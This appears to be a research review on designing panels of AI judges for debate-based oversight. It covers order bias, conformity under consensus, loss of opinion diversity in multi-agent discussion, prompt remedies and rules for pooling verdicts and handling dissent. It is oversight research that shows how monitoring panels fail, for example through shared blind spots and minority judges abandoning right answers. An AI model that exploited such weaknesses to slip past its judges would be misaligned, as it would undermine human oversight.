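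Judges can also share an error because they all read the same side first. When *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* swapped the order of the two responses, even one of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts. A simple precaution is to show each debater first to half the panel. This stops the bias from pushing every vote the same way, though individual judges will still have it.

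### Separate verdicts first

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges inside oversight debates. They used system prompts to give some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, and arranged the panels so that each belief was the majority view in an equal number of them. Accuracy near 50 percent therefore results from the design, and only the differences between procedures matter.

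With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as judges, a majority vote on separate verdicts was right 53.8 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by the judges' stated confidence was right 55.3 percent of the time. Judges who conferred but could still disagree were right 50.0 percent of the time. Panels that had to reach a consensus were right 44.0 percent of the time, significantly less often than all the others. Most of that loss in accuracy occurred in panels whose majority held the true belief. These panels were right in 93 percent of cases before they conferred and 82 percent afterwards.

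Requiring consensus mainly affected judges in the minority, who switched 25 percent of the time when they were free to disagree and 54 percent when the panel had to agree. In panels of seven copies, minority judges gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time.

By contrast, when Carro and colleagues used mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models, conferring raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In these panels, minorities that were right gave way 11.1 percent of the time, and minorities that were wrong corrected themselves 27.8 percent of the time. This is the best evidence that complete isolation has a drawback. However, the mixed judges also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. The accuracy figures also describe the average judge, and Carro and colleagues did not test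 voting in mixed panels, so a vote by the same seven judges before they conferred might have done as well.

Other tests of discussion are less encouraging. When *SLMJury* had small models debate whether answers were right or wrong, no debate beat its strongest member working alone. In *DeliberationBench*, Kaushal and Singh (2026) compared three ways of deliberating with picking the best response from a pool. Picking had a win rate of 82.5 percent over 270 questions, while the best form of deliberation reached 13.8 percent and cost at least 1.5 times as much. But picking the best response requires recognising it, which an overseer may be unable to do.

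Recording verdicts before the panel confers takes almost no extra effort, and the designer can still use that first vote if the discussion turns out to have added only conformity.

### How much variety does a group lose by talking?

Hiding the verdicts may not keep judges independent if they still read one another's reasoning. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) measures this most carefully, although it studied discussions of political opinions, not oversight.

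Each group had 25 agents running on one of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move to the left. Every agent had a role, such as nurse or accountant, and a starting opinion on a seven-point scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). Twelve agents started on each side, and one started neutral. About half the agents were told to favour information that supported their beliefs.

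The discussions lasted ten rounds. From the second round on, each agent read its own and its neighbours' previous reasoning, then wrote a new reply. The agents never saw one another's stated positions, confidence or roles. A separate model placed each reply on the scale. Its labels were within one step of a human annotator's in 92.5 percent of a sample.

Fadel and colleagues measured diversity by the variance of the positions,

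σ² = (1/*N*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²,

where *x*ᵢ is agent *i*'s position and *x̄* the group's average. The variance is 1 if half the agents are at each end of the scale and 0 if they all hold the same position.

For comparison, the same agents also ran alone, with the same roles and first-round replies, but after that each read only its own text. Their variance fell by 44 percent on average, from 0.573 to 0.324, nearly all of it in round 2. The instructions may explain some of this drop, since only the first-round prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their opinion.

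In 98 of the 108 group runs, the final variance was lower than for the same agents alone. Variance fell by 86 percent in complete networks, 82 percent in networks of two loosely connected communities, and 70 percent in small-world networks. The solo runs show that conversation did not cause all of this loss, since about half of the loss in the complete network occurred even without contact between agents.

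In 53 runs, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side, and in 21 of these every agent finished at the same extreme. DeGroot averaging would have brought the groups close to neutral, since their opinions started out balanced. When the agents worked alone, they became more moderate on average.

The effect of the network is less clear. The small-world groups kept significantly more variance than the fully connected ones, but the difference was no longer significant when Fadel and colleagues used the agents' self-declared positions. The two-community groups had almost as few links as the small-world ones, yet their final variance was closer to that of the fully connected groups. A designer therefore can't rely on sparse links to keep reviewers independent.

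### Prompts that slow the loss

Fadel and colleagues tried three remedies that left the network unchanged:

- Private Anchor has each agent write a private reply and a public one, and tells it how far to trust its own view, with more self-trust when several neighbours seem to be following the group.
- Order-balanced debate, which the paper calls OBMRD, removes near-duplicate arguments, brings back recent arguments for a side that has almost disappeared, and has the agent answer twice with the two sides in opposite orders. The agent changes its position only if both answers move the same way, and then by the smaller amount. An agent that has stayed put for two rounds has to answer a devil's advocate.
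- Role-grounded reasoning makes each agent begin with an observation from its own role and forbids it to use agreement as a reason.

The table compares them with ordinary discussion over the same 108 combinations of model, topic, network and random seed. The halving round is an average over the runs in which variance fell to half its starting value.

| Method | Variance after round 10 | Runs with more variance than ordinary discussion | Average halving round | Runs classed as consensus or one-sided |
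| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 0.113 | – | 2.84 | 53 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 | 3.88 | 46 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 0.169 | 68 | 2.85 | 36 |
| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 84 | 3.95 | 5 |
| Role-grounded reasoning | 0.187 | 74 | 3.64 | 47 |

Order-balanced debate did best and almost eliminated one-sided endings, but its groups still ended with less variance than the average for agents working alone. In most runs, the remedies delayed the loss of diversity by about a round. They could also do harm. In the ten runs where ordinary discussion had not reduced diversity, variance was lower with a remedy in 35 of 40 comparisons, although some of that is expected from chance variation between runs.

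These gains don't show that the remedies improve judgement, because the topics have no right answers and an agent that ignores good arguments also preserves variance. The model that scored the replies also helped run Private Anchor and order-balanced debate, so the measurement is not independent of those two methods. Fadel and colleagues also didn't test the devil's advocate separately from the rest of order-balanced debate.

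### Keeping dissent in view

Evidence for two other methods comes from questions with right answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed the labels that tell an agent which response is its own and which is a peer's. With the labels, when Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with a peer on medical questions, it adopted the peer's answer 80 percent of the time and kept its own 19 percent. Without them, the figures were 51 and 49 percent. It abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64 percent less often, but adopted a peer's right answer only 15 percent less often.

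Removing the labels that distinguish an agent's own text from its peers' is better than making agents more stubborn in general, because it preserves most of the useful corrections. The labels pushed agents towards their peers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. Removing them is easy enough to try with judges, though these experiments used problem-solving debates. Hiding names is not enough, because Fadel and colleagues' agents saw only index numbers for their neighbours and still converged, although their prompts did mark which text was the agent's own.

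Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, filter the messages between agents to keep minority answers in the debate. After each round, another language model picks the responses that disagree most with each other and with the majority, and passes them on unchanged. If three agents say 26 in the egg problem and one says 18, the filter stops three similar arguments from crowding out the one that subtracts the eggs used for muffins. The agents also see how certain each agent was of its response and which answer is most common.

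With four small models, this method's average score over six tests was 2.1 to 9.7 points higher than ordinary debate's and 1.1 to 5.9 points higher than a vote's. Much of the 9.7-point lead comes from one arithmetic test on which ordinary debate did worse than a single agent. Without that test, the lead is 5.0 points. Showing the leading answer without the filter raised average accuracy for two models and lowered it slightly for the other two, so the filter probably matters more than the running count. A designer who adapts the method for judges could leave the count out. The filter, like Feng and colleagues' routing method PEAR, is so far a tool for solving problems.

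Carro and colleagues tried something close to a devil's advocate in an oversight debate. After 105 people had judged a debate, each joined a chat in which two AI models argued opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which means three more people were right, a gain that could easily be chance. The judges had already read both sides, so more advocacy gave them little new information.

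### When should judges share evidence?

When judges work in isolation, most of them can miss a decisive fact. Suppose only one of five judges notices that a debater's quotation leaves out the word "not". If they vote without conferring, the wrong side wins 4–1. Judges have even more reason to share what they know when they have read different documents or run different checks, as in Liu and colleagues' problems where each agent knew one fact about an evacuation.

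People often recommend sharing evidence but withholding verdicts in such cases. The findings on conformity support this advice only if "evidence" is defined narrowly enough to exclude arguments for a verdict. Reading one another's reasoning made Hao and colleagues' agents switch more often, but not for the better. Fadel and colleagues' agents exchanged only reasoning, with no stated positions, and still lost most of their variety. An argument for a verdict reveals the verdict and may persuade for the same bad reasons.

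Judges can safely share findings that another judge can check without trusting the sender, such as a full quotation and its place in the source, or a calculation with its inputs. Each judge could write down a verdict and a list of such findings. A program would then merge the lists without names or verdicts, and each judge would check the findings and vote again in private. Judges could still guess a verdict from a finding, since a misquotation counts against the debater who made it, but they could confirm the misquotation directly. This procedure is an inference from separate results, and its value would depend on how often judges actually checked the findings.

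If the judges have all read the same transcript and none has found anything new to report, they have no reason to confer before the vote, because they would only be sharing opinions.

### How many rounds, and when to stop

The debaters rarely need many rounds, because additional ones seldom helped the judges in Kenton and colleagues' oversight experiments.

One exchange among the judges is probably enough. In Fadel and colleagues' groups, 62 to 69 percent of the total loss of variance had occurred by round 2, the first round in which members read each other. Carro and colleagues cite two studies of problem-solving debates. In one, accuracy stopped improving after four rounds, and in the other, additional rounds lowered it. This evidence is therefore indirect for judges of an oversight debate, but all of it favors a short discussion.

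The designer should set the debate's maximum length in advance. Stopping when everyone agrees is a bad rule because conformity also produces agreement, so the debate would end soonest in the panels that conform fastest. A better rule is to stop early when a round produces no new finding that the judges can check.

More time is worthwhile if the judges can gather evidence themselves, for example by running code or searching documents. Each judge should then follow its own line of inquiry for a while before reading the others' results. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, people kept their best solutions when contact was intermittent. Working separately delays the decision and uses more computation. It also risks leaving the judges divided at the deadline, as many groups were in Zollman's simulations when firm opinions were combined with few links.

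### Pooling the verdicts

Taking the majority of the separate verdicts is a sensible default, and weighting them by confidence may help a little. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had judged the same debate. A majority vote was right in 45 groups, and a vote weighted by confidence was right in only two more. Confidence was somewhat informative, since about 61 percent of all individual verdicts were right, compared with 75 percent of those given with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

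The weights should use the confidence that judges report before they confer, because an early weighted vote keeps information that later discussion would erase. Discussion raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy. Among the AI judges, dissenters given the true belief were more confident than those given the false one, yet gave in more often when the panel consisted of copies.

A different rule suits judges who look for flaws instead of choosing a side. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of models searched for faulty steps in another model's reasoning. A majority vote kept only the flaws that most judges had marked at exactly the same step, so it found only 38 to 63 percent of the flaws. Combining all the judges' findings into one list captured most of the benefit of having several judges. Discussion beat this list in four of six panels and did worse in two. For oversight,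 this suggests collecting every reported flaw and checking each one, since a flaw that only one judge finds can still be serious.

When accepting a wrong answer would be dangerous, the designer can require every judge to approve. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this rule for committees that review database code. If the five judges from the earlier example voted independently, they would accept only 0.24 percent of wrong answers, but they would also reject 83 percent of right ones. If four of them copied the first, they would accept 30 percent of wrong answers. Unanimity therefore offers little protection unless the judges vote separately, and even then shared errors will weaken that protection.

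### What to do with a lasting minority

Some judges will still disagree after they have seen all the evidence. Pressing them harder to agree would remove the disagreement without settling the question, as the consensus panels showed. The designer can accept the majority's verdict and record the dissent, or send the case to a stronger check.

Averaging judges' scores can hide the most important disagreements. *aipsy-judge* found that its judges differed systematically on clinical safety, and it warns against averaging when one of them is an outlier on the most dangerous cases. The scores alone can't show whether the outlier was careless or was the only judge to notice the danger. If a dissenter points to a checkable flaw, someone should therefore check it, even if the vote was 4–1.

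Agreement sometimes needs checking too. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for cases in which a panel is likely to accept a false statement because its members share a blind spot, and checks these against outside sources. That approach suits oversight because isolating the judges and having them vote can't reveal a flaw that they all miss.

The amount of checking depends on how often the panel splits. If the five independent judges sent only their 3–2 splits for review, 44 percent of cases would need review, and the panel would be right on 94 percent of the rest. Real judges with correlated errors would split less often, so there would be less to review, but more of their mistakes would be unanimous and so escape review. The designer should also send a random sample of unanimous verdicts for review, to measure how often the whole panel is wrong.
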